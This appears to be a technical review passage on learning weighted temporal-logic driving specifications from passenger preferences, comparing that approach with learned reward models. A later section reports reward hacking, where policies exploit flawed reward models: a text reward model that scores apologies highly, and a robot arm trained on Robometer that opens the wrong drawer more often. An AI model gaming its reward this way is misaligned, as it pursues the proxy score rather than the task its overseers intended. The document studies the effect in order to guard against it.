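Shah and colleagues describe a way to remove contradictory answers, which their learner needs because it discards every candidate that conflicts with any answer. They distinguish conflicts among comparisons, such as cycles, from conflicts between a comparison and two labels. An example of the second kind is a passenger who prefers a smooth ride to a jerky one but labels the smooth ride unacceptable and the jerky one acceptable.

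If a program stores the preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each worse trajectory to the better one, it can find both kinds in a single pass. For automata, Shah and colleagues use the SAT solver. When no solution exists, the solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that can't all be true. The program then drops the answers behind these constraints or asks the person to correct them.

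A core identifies answers that conflict, but not which one is wrong. In the example with the smooth and jerky rides, the core contains two labels and a comparison, and removing any one of them resolves the conflict. Dropping all three may discard two correct answers, so asking the passenger those three questions again is a better use of her time.

The SAT solver also misses cycles that involve only comparisons. Under the membership assumption, preferring A to B means only that if B is acceptable, so is A. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the three trajectories must be all acceptable or all unacceptable, which isn't a contradiction. The solver reports no problem until a label shows that one of them differs from the others, so a program should also search the comparison graph for cycles.

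Wrong labels also make it harder to find the smallest automaton. If the solver finds no three-state automaton that fits the answers, one of the answers may be wrong, or the correct automaton may need four states. Always dropping answers may discard correct ones, but always adding states may make the specification fit a mistake. It is safer to drop answers only if no automaton of any size could fit them, and to check surprising labels with the person.

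Shah and colleagues tested their method on the sixth Tomita language by reversing some of the answers. The learner needed more questions as the error rate rose, because it dropped more answers and had to replace the lost information.

### Keeping a probability for each set of weights

Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, take a Bayesian approach. They keep many candidate sets of weights and update the probability of each after every answer. The formula itself is fixed, and all the trajectories satisfy it. The learner works as follows:

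1. It draws M sets of positive weights at random and gives each a probability of 1/M.
2. It asks about the unused pair with the highest expected information gain.
3. It multiplies the probability of each candidate by the probability that the candidate gave to the person's answer. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until one candidate reaches a set probability, such as 99%, or it reaches the question limit or runs out of pairs. It returns the most likely candidate.

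(The printed pseudocode joins the conditions for continuing with "or", so the learner would keep asking until all the limits had been reached. The text makes clear that any one of them should stop it.)

They calculate the probability of an answer with the Bradley–Terry model, using weighted robustness as the score. Suppose only two candidates remain, each with a probability of 50%. A scores 1 higher than B under the first candidate and 1 lower under the second. If the passenger chooses A, that answer had a probability of 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second. Because the candidates were equally likely before the answer, these are also their new probabilities. The next table continues with two more pairs that have the same score differences.

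| Answer | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| Fits the first candidate | 73% | 27% |
| Fits the first candidate | 88% | 12% |
| Fits the second candidate | 73% | 27% |

The third answer contradicts the first two, but it only cancels one of them and eliminates neither candidate. To reach 99%, the first candidate would need five more answers in its favor than against it.

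### Why the scale matters

Multiplying all the root weights by ten leaves every ranking unchanged but multiplies the score differences by ten. Under the first candidate, the probability that the passenger chooses A then rises from 0.73 to 0.99995. The learner would pass the 99% threshold after one answer and stop asking questions.

The random draws also differ in size, so without a correction, candidates with large weights would give more extreme probabilities than candidates with small ones. Because the root weights can be rescaled freely, Karagulle and colleagues scale them to set a minimum difference between any two trajectories. This minimum is log((1 − u)/u), where u, a number between 0 and 0.5, is the highest probability a candidate may give to its less likely answer. With u = 0.36, as in their study with people, the minimum is about 0.58, and each candidate gives its more likely answer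 a probability of at least 64%.

This has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. If 17 trajectories are all at least 0.58 apart, the best and the worst are at least 9.2 apart. Under the model, a person then has less than a 1 in 9,000 chance of choosing the worst over the best, even though people can easily press the wrong button. Exact ties are also a problem, because multiplying a difference of 0 still gives 0.

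Repeated questions could help set the scale. If a passenger makes a mistake on 10% of typical pairs, a typical difference should be about log 9, or 2.2.

### What the bound guarantees

Karagulle and colleagues compare the most likely candidate with the candidate that matches the most answers. Their theorem says that these two agree on at least

1 − log(1 − u) / log(u)

of the questions asked so far. The bound is about 95% for u = 0.1, 56% for u = 0.36 and 44% for u = 0.4. With 12 questions and u = 0.36, the two candidates can therefore disagree on at most five.

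The proof assumes that some candidate matches every answer, which the theorem doesn't state. Without this assumption, one slip can break the bound. Take u = 0.36, 12 answers and two candidates:

- The first candidate matches 11 answers and gives each a probability of 0.64. On the last question, it gives a score difference of 20 in favor of the ride that the passenger, by mistake, doesn't choose.
- The second candidate matches none of the 12 answers but gives each a probability of 0.36.

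The slip reduces the first candidate's total probability for the 12 answers to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The second candidate's total is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the learner picks the second candidate, even though it got all 12 questions wrong. The two candidates agree on only one of them, or 8%, which is far below the bound of 56%. If the learner had counted correct pairs instead, it would have chosen the first candidate by 11 to 0.

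Allowing for occasional mistakes would fix this example. If the learner assumes that 10% of answers are uniformly random, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, and the first candidate becomes about 39 times as likely as the second.

Preferences for violations cause a similar problem. Suppose a full stop scores 1 under two candidates, while a rolling stop scores −1 under the first and −3 under the second. If the passenger prefers the rolling stop, neither candidate can reproduce her choice, but the probability of the first rises from 50% to 87% because its score for the rolling stop is less negative. The sign guarantee still holds, but the answer has shifted the weights. A Bayesian learner should set such answers aside before updating. Karagulle and colleagues avoid this problem by showing only trajectories that satisfy the formula.

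### Tests with simulated answers

They tested the method on two driving tasks. In the first, a car had to stop while keeping at least 2 m from a pedestrian on a crossing. In the second, it had to overtake another car at the same minimum distance. Each formula also contained conditions that every reasonable ride meets, which gave the learner more weights to adjust. Professional racing drivers recorded 17 trajectories per task in a simulator, following cues such as "aggressive" or "cautious". This gave 136 possible pairs for each task.

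A program then answered the questions using randomly chosen "true" weights. The table shows results over 100 runs of each test.

| | Pedestrian crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Median questions, chosen by information gain | 10 | 10 |
| Median questions, chosen at random | 25.5 | 24 |
| Mean questions, chosen by information gain | 18.1 | 10.4 |
| Mean questions, chosen at random | 37.0 | 26.1 |
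| Runs that found the true weights, without noise | 98% | 100% |
| Runs that found the true weights, with noise and at most 12 questions | 96% | 97% |
| Average agreement on all pairs if the true weights were not among the candidates | 88.2% | 82.9% |

Choosing questions well, rather than at random, cut the median number needed by more than half. The learner found the true weights just as often with random questions, in 98% and 100% of runs. The mean is higher for the pedestrian task because a few runs needed many questions.

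The last row is the most realistic, because a person's weights, if they exist, will almost never be among the random draws. In that case, the learner agreed with the true weights on over 95% of the questions it had asked, but on a smaller share of all pairs.

The noise was fairly easy for the learner to handle because the program gave random answers mostly when two trajectories had similar scores under the true weights, which is when mistakes are most likely under the Bradley–Terry model. The test therefore doesn't cover a distracted passenger who gets an easy pair wrong.

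Another test varied u. With small values, the learner almost always matched the training answers but did badly on other pairs. A single mismatch was enough to rule out a candidate, and the learner had no good way to choose among the many that remained. Values between 0.32 and 0.46 worked best and needed fewer than 12 questions. The theorem's bound is therefore strongest for the values of u that worked worst, and the agreement it guarantees at u = 0.4 is below 50%.

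### The driving-simulator study

Eleven people sat in the simulator, with its motion switched off, and answered up to 12 questions per task. They watched the two rides in each pair one after the other and could replay them. After training, each person compared the ride that the learned weights ranked highest with the lowest-ranked ride, the middle-ranked one and a random one. Each task took less than 20 minutes. The researchers discarded one participant's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

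The learned weights matched 94% of the training answers and 79% of the 63 validation answers. The published percentages imply that the weights matched all three validation answers in 12 cases, two of the three in five cases, and only one in the other four. In the 17 cases where the most likely candidate reached the 99% threshold, the weights matched 86% of the validation answers. The four cases below the threshold included three of the four with only one match, so low confidence was a useful warning of poor validation results.

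A perfect fit to the training answers was a weaker sign of success. Of the 11 cases with a perfect fit, the weights also matched all the validation answers in eight, compared with four of the other ten cases.

These results suggest that the learner was too confident. With u = 0.36 and 17 trajectories, the minimum spacing implies that if the learner had found a participant's true weights, that participant should agree with at least 97% of the validation predictions on average. Even in the 17 confident cases, participants agreed with only 86%. The weights may have been wrong, the participants may have made mistakes, or the scale may have been too large. Nobody answered the validation questions twice, so there isn't enough data to distinguish between these explanations.

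Every validation question also included the highest-ranked ride, so a learner that found each person's favorite but ordered the other 16 rides at random could have matched every answer.

Karagulle and colleagues examined the question logs of six participants. In the pedestrian task, three of them compared rides 2 and 10, which were 169 apart in Euclidean distance, but none compared rides 0 and 2, which were 79 apart. This fits the idea that information gain favors pairs people can tell apart. However, the weights learned from one participant's answers about other pairs ranked ride 0 second and ride 2 eleventh, so a filter based on distance might have removed a pair that mattered to her.

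The number of replays a participant asked for was a poor measure of doubt. In the pedestrian task, one participant asked for no replays and another asked for five, but the learned weights matched all of both participants' answers.

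## Testing, reading and using a learned formula

Weights that fit a passenger's answers may still fail on rides she has never compared. Before a car uses the formula, someone should check how well it predicts new answers, whether one changed answer would alter it, what its weights mean, and how a car that follows it would drive.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

To test predictions, a researcher sets some of the passenger's answers aside, fits the weights to the rest, and counts how many of the held-out answers the formula predicts correctly. Guessing would get half of them right. If the passenger answers inconsistently, even the best formula will get some wrong.

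The held-out pairs should contain rides that don't appear in the training pairs. Suppose the passenger prefers A to B and B to C in training, and the test pair is A and C. Any weights that fit both training answers will put A above C, so a correct prediction is no evidence that the formula has captured her taste.

Small test sets also leave a lot of uncertainty about a formula's accuracy. If 35 of 50 answers are used for training, 15 remain for testing. A formula that predicts 12 of those correctly has a measured accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%.

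### The Formula 1 test

In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues tested their exact method on a much larger set of comparisons, taken from the Italian Grand Prix at Monza. They learned weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested them on the 2025 race. They left out 2023 because a false start had shortened that race from 53 laps to 51. For each pair of cars, they treated the one that finished ahead as preferred, without asking anyone for preferences.

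The formula joins five conditions with "and":

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Completion | Eventually, the share of laps completed is at least 0 |
| Starting position | At the start, the car is in 20th place or better |
| Pace against the car in front | The difference in lap time is always at most 20 seconds |
| Lap times | Outside periods when all cars must slow down, the corrected lap time is always at most 150 seconds |
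| Pit stops | Eventually, if the car is in the pits, it spends at most 30 seconds there |

The corrected lap time leaves out time in the pits and the effect of fuel. A full load of 100 kg adds 3.3 seconds per lap at the assumed rate of 0.033 seconds per kilogram. Karagulle and colleagues also rescaled every signal to run from 0 to 1 within each year, so that signals with large values would not dominate.

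The pit-stop condition, as printed, hardly measures pit stops. In the original units, a car that spends 25 seconds in the pits has a margin of 5 on that lap and 30 on every lap without a stop. "Always" would have made slow stops count, but the condition uses "eventually", which takes the largest weighted value, so the stop has no effect unless it falls on a lap with an unusually large weight.

Karagulle and colleagues ran the test with and without the cars that failed to start or finish. Their solver had a four-hour limit and started from the best of 10,000 random draws. For comparison, they ran random sampling 1,000 times with 1,000 draws each. The table shows the share of pairs in the correct order in the 2025 race. (The printed definition of accuracy counts the wrongly ordered pairs, which must be a slip.)

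| Method | Without non-finishers | With non-finishers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, mean ± standard deviation | 84.8% ± 1.3% | 76.6% ± 9.7% |
| Exact method, stopped after four hours | 84.97% | 81.05% |

The exact method's percentages correspond to 130 of 153 pairs ordered correctly among 18 cars, and 154 of 190 among 20. Without non-finishers, its total is therefore less than half a pair above the average for random sampling. Karagulle and colleagues say the solver improved the accuracy of its starting point by up to 5%, but these results show hardly any improvement.

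With non-finishers included, the gain was about 4.5 percentage points, less than half a standard deviation, so a single run of random sampling could easily have done better. The solver also started from ten times as many draws as each run it was compared with, which may explain part of the gain. The 190 test pairs all come from one race, so they are far from independent.

Ordering cars after the race is also easier than forecasting the result. Apart from penalties, adding up each car's raw lap times would give almost the exact order of the cars that completed every lap. Karagulle and colleagues tried forecasting by applying the learned formula to the laps completed so far. With non-finishers excluded, it ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly after five laps, about as many as with the whole race. But a forecaster on lap five wouldn't know which cars to exclude. The published table also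 lacks a natural baseline, which is to predict that the cars will finish in their current order.

### The risk of overfitting

The formula has enough weights to fit chance patterns in the training races. "Always" and "eventually" give each of the 53 laps its own weight, so the formula has more than 200 weights. Three races with 20 cars each supply at most 570 pairs, which compare only 60 drives.

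An expert could reduce this risk by using one weight for every ten laps instead of one for each lap. She could also fix some weights in advance, which Karagulle and colleagues allow in their definition of the learning problem.

Another option is to penalize weights that are far from 1. The exact method works with the logarithms of the weights, so penalizing the absolute values of these logarithms would keep the problem linear. The penalty would keep the result close to ordinary robustness unless other weights fit the answers clearly better.

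### Changing one answer

A formula can predict well and still depend heavily on a single answer. In the robot experiment described earlier, reversing one of the five answers changed the robot's path, as did reversing all five.

The ten trajectories in that experiment came from random sets of weights. For each set of answers, the robot took the path with the highest weighted robustness under the learned formula. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that the method responds to even small changes in preferences.

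Responding to a real change of mind is useful, but the learner can't distinguish one from a mistaken answer. One wrong answer out of five could have sent the robot along a different path.

Several sets of weights can fit the same answers, and several paths can have the same highest score, so part of the difference may not come from the answers. For example, the robot always starts at (1, 1), one unit from two of the walls. Staying inside the room is one of the conditions joined by "and", so a path's score is at most 1 times the total weight on that condition at the start. If this weight is 0.05, many paths may reach the maximum of 0.05, and the solver can return any of them.

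A useful control would be to repeat the learning on the unchanged answers with different random starting points. If the paths vary between these runs, a new path after one answer is reversed shows very little about the effect of that reversal.

With random sampling, checking the effect of each answer takes almost no extra time. The program can keep its 1,000 draws, reverse each answer in turn, and recount each draw's correct pairs. One reversal can lower the best draw's count by one and raise another's by one. So if the best draw is at least three pairs ahead of every draw that ranks the rides differently, no single wrong answer can change the ranking.

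Comparing the highest-ranked rides and the resulting paths is better than comparing the weights, because very different weights can produce the same behavior.

### Do larger weights mean greater importance?

Karagulle and colleagues present readable weights as an advantage over neural networks. In their 2025 paper, they say that each weight "quantifies the relative importance" of a condition or moment. This is often wrong for the multiplicative weights they use, as rides A and B showed earlier.

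Suppose a ride satisfies two conditions joined by "and", with margins of 2 and 3. If both weights are 1, the score is min(2, 3) = 2, which comes from the first condition. If the first condition's weight rises to 2, the score is min(4, 3) = 3, which comes from the second condition. Raising the first condition's weight has therefore stopped it from determining this ride's score.

The original weighting by Mehdipour and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this. With weights of 2 and 1, the two values become 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67 and 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the condition with the larger weight determines the score.

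The next table, worked out from the two definitions, shows whether raising a part's weight makes that part more or less likely to determine the result.

| Operator | Values being compared | Multiplicative weights | Original weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | positive | less likely | more likely |
| "and", "always" | negative | more likely | more likely |
| "or", "eventually" | positive | more likely | more likely |
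| "or", "eventually" | negative | less likely | more likely |

The original weighting is easier to read, but its weights lose most of their effect when an operator has many parts. In an "always" over 100 moments with equal weights, each positive margin is multiplied by 0.99. Doubling the weight on one moment lowers that moment's factor only to about 0.98.

The problem affects the conclusions of the Formula 1 test. Without non-finishers, Karagulle and colleagues rank starting position as the most important part, followed by lap times, pit stops, pace against the car in front and completion. With non-finishers, lap times come first, then completion, then starting position and pit stops, and finally pace against the car in front. They suggest that such findings could help teams with strategy, but describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

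The formula joins all five parts with "and". If these lists rank the parts by weight, the top part is, other things being equal, the least likely to decide the score of a car that satisfies the formula. A team that wants to know what matters in a race should not rely on these lists.

### Scale, units and equivalent weights

The size of a weight also depends on the units. If an expert changes the gap from metres to centimetres, every margin becomes 100 times larger. Dividing the gap's weight by 100 then restores the original scores, so a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.01 can describe the same preference. Rescaling the signals to run from 0 to 1 makes the weights easier to compare, but they then depend on the highest and lowest values in the data, so one extremely slow lap would compress the differences among all the others.

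Weights at different levels of a formula can also compensate for each other, because only their product, which Karagulle and colleagues call the base weight, affects the score. Take a formula that joins "always large enough gap" and "always low enough speed" with "and". The two sets of weights below give every ride exactly the same score:

| Weight | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Gap condition as a whole | 1 | 0.2 |
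| Each moment of the gap condition | 0.2 | 1 |
| Speed condition as a whole | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each moment of the speed condition | 1 | 1 |
| Product for gap | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product for speed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Anyone who looked only at the weights on whole conditions would conclude that the gap has the larger weight in the first set and the smaller weight in the second.

Even the products may not be unique. If a passenger prefers a ride with margins of 2 and 2 to one with margins of 1 and 1, any positive weights fit that preference.

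The exact method can measure this freedom. Once the solver has found the highest number of correctly ordered pairs, an expert can hold that number fixed and have the solver find the smallest and largest possible ratio between two products. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so the problem stays linear. If the ratio can range from 0.1 to 10, the answers don't determine which of the two weights should be larger.

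Counting how often each condition decides a score is more informative than reading the weights. In the earlier example with rides F, A and B, the solver gave the gap a weight of about 0.67 and the speed a weight of 1.

| Ride | Gap margin × weight | Speed margin × weight | Condition that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.34 | 2 | gap |
| A | 2.01 | 1 | speed |
| B | 0.67 | 3 | gap |

The gap has the smaller weight but determines two of the three scores. Repeating this count on a few hundred realistic rides would show which conditions determine the ranking in practice. An expert could then remove one condition at a time and see how many pairs change order.

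### From a formula to a controller

To drive the car, a program has to go beyond ranking recorded rides and find a new trajectory, a task known as controller synthesis. The weights have already been learned from known trajectories, so the program uses them to choose the steering and acceleration that give the highest weighted robustness, given how the car can move.

Once the weights are known, the products that made learning difficult are no longer a problem. If the car's motion and the predicates are linear, the task becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which Karagulle and colleagues use an encoding by Cardona, Kamale and Vasile.

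The sign guarantee from learning also applies when choosing a trajectory. If the car can follow at least one trajectory with positive ordinary robustness, that trajectory also has positive weighted robustness. The highest-scoring trajectory scores at least as high, so it also satisfies the formula. A program that may have to stop before finding it can require positive robustness as a separate constraint.

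Mehdipour and colleagues had already tried synthesis with hand-set weights. In a task almost the same as the robot task above, a vehicle had to visit A or B on its way to C. It went through A when A had twice the weight of B, and through B when the weights were swapped. Each calculation took about 1.2 seconds. The choice between A and B is an "or", where a larger weight does make a satisfied part more decisive.

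Weighted robustness is not a safety margin. If the gap condition has a weight of 10, a car only 10 cm beyond the minimum gap scores 1 on that condition. With a weight of 0.1, the car would have to be 10 m beyond the minimum to score the same. A controller that needs a margin for sensor errors or gusts of wind should therefore also require a minimum ordinary robustness.

### Controllers that exploit the formula

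A controller can also find behavior that scores well but that no passenger would choose. The 4C method of 2024, whose name is short for "custom-and-correct-by-construction controller", addresses this by combining the learned formula with a recorded drive. It minimizes

distance from the recorded drive − λ × weighted robustness,

while requiring the weighted robustness to be positive. The number λ controls how far the car may depart from the recording to suit the passenger's preferences.

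The researchers tested it on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, where the car had to stay at least 2 m from the pedestrian. With λ = 0, the weights had no effect and the car roughly followed the recording. As λ rose, the car departed further from the recording. For one set of simulated preferences, the car crossed before the pedestrian arrived, although the recorded driver had stopped for him.

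When the researchers left out the recording, the car slowed down or steered towards the edge of the lane to get as far from the pedestrian as possible. This raised its score, but people rarely drive that way. The formula had no condition about staying near the middle of the lane, and the passenger's comparisons could not add one.

They also gave the method a recording in which the driver came too close to the pedestrian. The planned trajectories still kept the required distance because the formula, unlike the recording, was a constraint.

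### What people have tested

The 4C researchers then ran a study in which four people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person recorded several drives and answered up to 20 comparison questions. The program learned weights from the answers and planned a new trajectory based on the recorded drive that those weights ranked highest.

Three of the four preferred this trajectory to a second generated version, which they found unnatural. But three of the four also preferred their own recorded drive to this trajectory because the drive felt smoother. The researchers suggest that the jerkier motion came partly from their planning model, which was simpler than the simulator's physics, so the simulated car couldn't follow the plan exactly.

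This mismatch also limits the safety guarantee, which covers the planned trajectory but not the one the car drives. An ordinary margin larger than the expected tracking error would help too.

Four people are too few for general conclusions, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the learned weights. A better test would show each passenger three trajectories planned the same way, using her own weights, another passenger's weights, and weights all equal to 1. If she didn't prefer the first, the learned weights would have added nothing she could notice. An earlier pilot study by Karagulle and colleagues, with eight participants, tested how well learned weights matched people's choices between ready-made trajectories, without planning new ones.

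### Planning time

A car may have to replan whenever something unexpected happens, so the calculation must also be fast. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) calls mixed-integer linear programming the dominant approach to STL synthesis and proposes a logic solver as a faster alternative for systems with discrete states.

Mixed-integer methods can become very slow as tasks grow. In *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (2026), the researchers gave the solver SCIP up to 10,000 seconds per run. It found a satisfying trajectory in all ten runs of the smallest task but in only one of ten runs of the largest. That run took 5,046 seconds. Their method, which avoids whole-number variables, solved the largest task in 134.5 seconds.

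Adding weights doesn't change the formula's logical structure, so a planner for a learned formula must make the same discrete choices. Even 134.5 seconds is far too long for a car already approaching a crossing. For now, a program could plan such trajectories in advance, and a simpler controller could follow them.

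## How this compares with learning a reward model from preferences

Most systems that learn from comparisons fit a reward model instead of a temporal logic formula. The model gives each trajectory a score, and the system then looks for behavior that scores highly. Nobody has to write a formula first, so this also works for tasks that are hard to describe exactly. But if the reward model gives an unsafe trajectory a high score, nothing else stops the robot from following it.

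### From hand-picked features to neural networks

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to learn how a simulated car should drive. People struggle to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or give a trajectory a numerical score, but they can usually say which of two trajectories they prefer.

The reward was linear in features that engineers chose, so the learner only had to find a weight for each. Suppose the features are a ride's gap margin and speed margin, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Ride A from the earlier examples has margins of 3 and 1, so it scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.7. Ride B has margins of 1 and 3 and scores 1.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the passenger chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that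 fitting these weights is logistic regression on the differences between the two trajectories' features.

Sadigh and colleagues chose their questions by volume removal, described earlier, and generated new trajectories for each question. Their learner found the right reward faster than versions that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories.

In the same year, Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The network assigns a reward to each step, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the total rewards of two short segments of behavior. Engineers no longer have to guess which features matter, but the network has far more to learn. Palan and colleagues called learning from preferences very inefficient for this reason. Each choice between two trajectories provides at most one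 bit of information.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, describe the same dilemma for rewards learned from demonstrations. Some methods work only if the reward is linear in predefined features, while less structured ones need enormous amounts of data.

Developers now avoid much of this by starting with a network already trained on other data. To build a reward model for a chatbot, they typically take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single score. According to Liu and colleagues, the new layer takes 4,096 numbers as input in a model such as LLaMA 7B. The developers then train the chatbot to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

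*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trained a reward model on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, starting from a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. A program made all the comparisons by pairing expert recordings with failed attempts, recordings of the requested task with recordings of other tasks, and normal recordings with ones that ran partly backwards. These pairs show what success looks like, but they don't show what a particular person prefers. In the applications tested, robots succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often with Robometer as with the best alternative.

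### When a policy exploits its reward model

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually make behavior worse by a more reliable standard.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third output is the worst but has the highest learned reward. This hardly matters at first, because the model produces that output only 2% of the time.

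Under the usual penalty for changing behavior, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller τ means a weaker penalty. Applying this formula to the example gives the following table.

| τ | First output | Second output | Third output | Average learned reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
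| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The learned reward rises in every row, but the true acceptability rises at first and then falls well below its starting point, so someone who watched only the reward would miss the decline.

This also happens with current models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model for text that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. The arm's success rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the share of attempts in which it opened the upper drawer instead rose from 14.1% to 25.0%.

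The same training with the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error. The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

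A standard accuracy check would not have revealed Robometer's weakness on wrong-drawer failures. Given one successful and one failed attempt chosen at random, Robometer scores the successful one higher 85% of the time. When the failed attempt is a wrong-drawer failure, this drops to 54%, little better than guessing. Only about one failure in six was of this kind, so the overall figure stayed high. These figures imply that Robometer was right about 91% of the time on the other failures.

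Luo and colleagues also repaired this by re-rendering each recording with the other drawer back in its original position, so that moving it could no longer raise the score. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 1.9 points.

Controllers can exploit a logic formula too, like the car that steered towards the edge of its lane to get away from a pedestrian. But if the planner requires the formula to hold, any exploit must still satisfy the formula.

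### The driving study

In their driving study, whose journal version appeared in 2024, Karagulle and colleagues compared weighted STL with two other ways of learning from preferences. Eight people aged 25 to 35 took part, six of them men. For each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, the researchers simulated a hundred lawful trajectories and arranged them in fifty pairs. Each participant chose the better trajectory in every pair.

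Both baselines used the trajectory's Fourier transform, divided into five frequency bands, and its ordinary robustness as features. The Fourier transform shows how much of a trajectory's movement is slow or rapid. One baseline was a linear Bradley–Terry model. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, which used the difference between two trajectories' features to predict which trajectory the person would choose.

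For each participant, the researchers split the fifty pairs at random into 35 for training and 15 for testing, and did this ten times. The table shows the average share of pairs that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Crossing, training | Crossing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random sampling | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient descent | 80.2% | 72.4% | not run | not run |
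| Bradley–Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| SVM | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

On a test set of 15 pairs, random sampling correctly predicts an average of 0.05 more pairs than the SVM at the stop sign and 0.4 more at the crossing. The paper gives no spread for these averages and plots separate results for only four of the eight participants, so readers cannot tell whether even the larger difference would hold for other people. The results support the claim that weighted STL can predict preferences about as well as simple alternatives, but not the claim that it predicts them better. With gradient descent, weighted STL did worse than both baselines at the stop sign.

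The researchers also tested whether each method would choose a lawful trajectory over an unlawful one. They simulated a hundred trajectories that broke the stop-sign rule and paired each with a lawful one. They used only one participant's answers, training each method first on her fifty pairs of lawful trajectories, then again with fifty lawful–unlawful pairs added.

| Method | Chose the lawful trajectory after training on lawful pairs only | After adding unlawful examples |
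|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 40% | 87% |
| SVM | 31% | 100% |

When trained only on lawful pairs, both baselines did worse than chance. They must have learned something from the lawful rides that led to wrong predictions about unlawful ones. For example, if a participant prefers lawful rides that stop close to the line, and so have small margins, the model may give robustness a weight of −1. Robustness then adds −1 to the score of a lawful ride with a robustness of 1 and +1 to the score of an unlawful ride with a robustness of −1, so this term favors the unlawful ride.

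(The 87% needs some explanation. The paper describes the second test set as fifty pairs, but 87% of fifty is 43.5. Either the figure is an average over several runs or the test set had a different size.)

### How much the safety test shows

The 100% for weighted STL follows from the sign guarantee, so the researchers could have predicted it before collecting any answers. The test does show that a model trained only on safe behavior may fail badly on unsafe behavior, even if one of its features measures how well a trajectory follows the rule.

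The comparison was also uneven because only weighted STL had the rule built in as a fixed constraint. A program could give any reward model the same advantage by ranking all trajectories that satisfy the rule above all that violate it, and using the reward only to order trajectories within each group. The Bradley–Terry model and the SVM would then also have chosen the trajectory that satisfied the rule 100% of the time, so the safety comes from the rule rather than the learned weights.

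The baselines were also much simpler than current reward models. Neither used a neural network, and the Fourier features discard the order of events, which matters when a car has to slow down, stop and stay stopped. The SVM isn't strictly a reward model, since it classifies pairs without scoring each trajectory individually. It could therefore predict that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which would leave a controller with nothing to maximize.

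### A fixed boundary and the cost of getting it wrong

A boundary that preference answers cannot move still has an advantage over a reward that adds up points. Suppose two rides have ten recorded moments each. The first stays 3 m above the minimum gap throughout. The second stays 5 m above it at nine moments but falls 1 m below it at the other. Adding up the margins favors the second ride, 44 m to 30 m, even though it violates the minimum gap.

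| Ride | Minimum margin | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m at all ten moments | 3 | 30 |
| 5 m at nine moments, −1 m at one | −1 | 44 |

The ride that breaks the rule has the higher sum. A designer could subtract a penalty for each violation, but the penalty would have to exceed 14 points here to reverse the ranking. If both rides lasted a hundred moments, still with only one violation, the sums would be 300 and 494, and the penalty would have to exceed 194. A penalty of 100 would therefore be large enough for the short rides but not for the long ones. With robustness, the designer doesn't have to tune a penalty, because any violation makes the score negative.

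This protection covers only what someone has written down, and the drawer experiment shows how easily people can leave something out. The completion signal measured whether the middle drawer was open but did not penalize opening the upper one as well. After training with this signal, wrong-drawer failures hardly changed, but the share of all attempts in which the arm opened the upper drawer rose by 5 percentage points.

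An STL formula could prevent this by requiring that the middle drawer eventually opens by at least 54 mm and that the upper drawer never opens more than 20 mm beyond its starting position, which are the thresholds the researchers used to classify attempts. The robot would then need a reliable way to measure both drawers. This is easy in simulation, but in a kitchen someone would have to build a sensor or vision system for every predicate. A reward model that works directly from camera images avoids that work.

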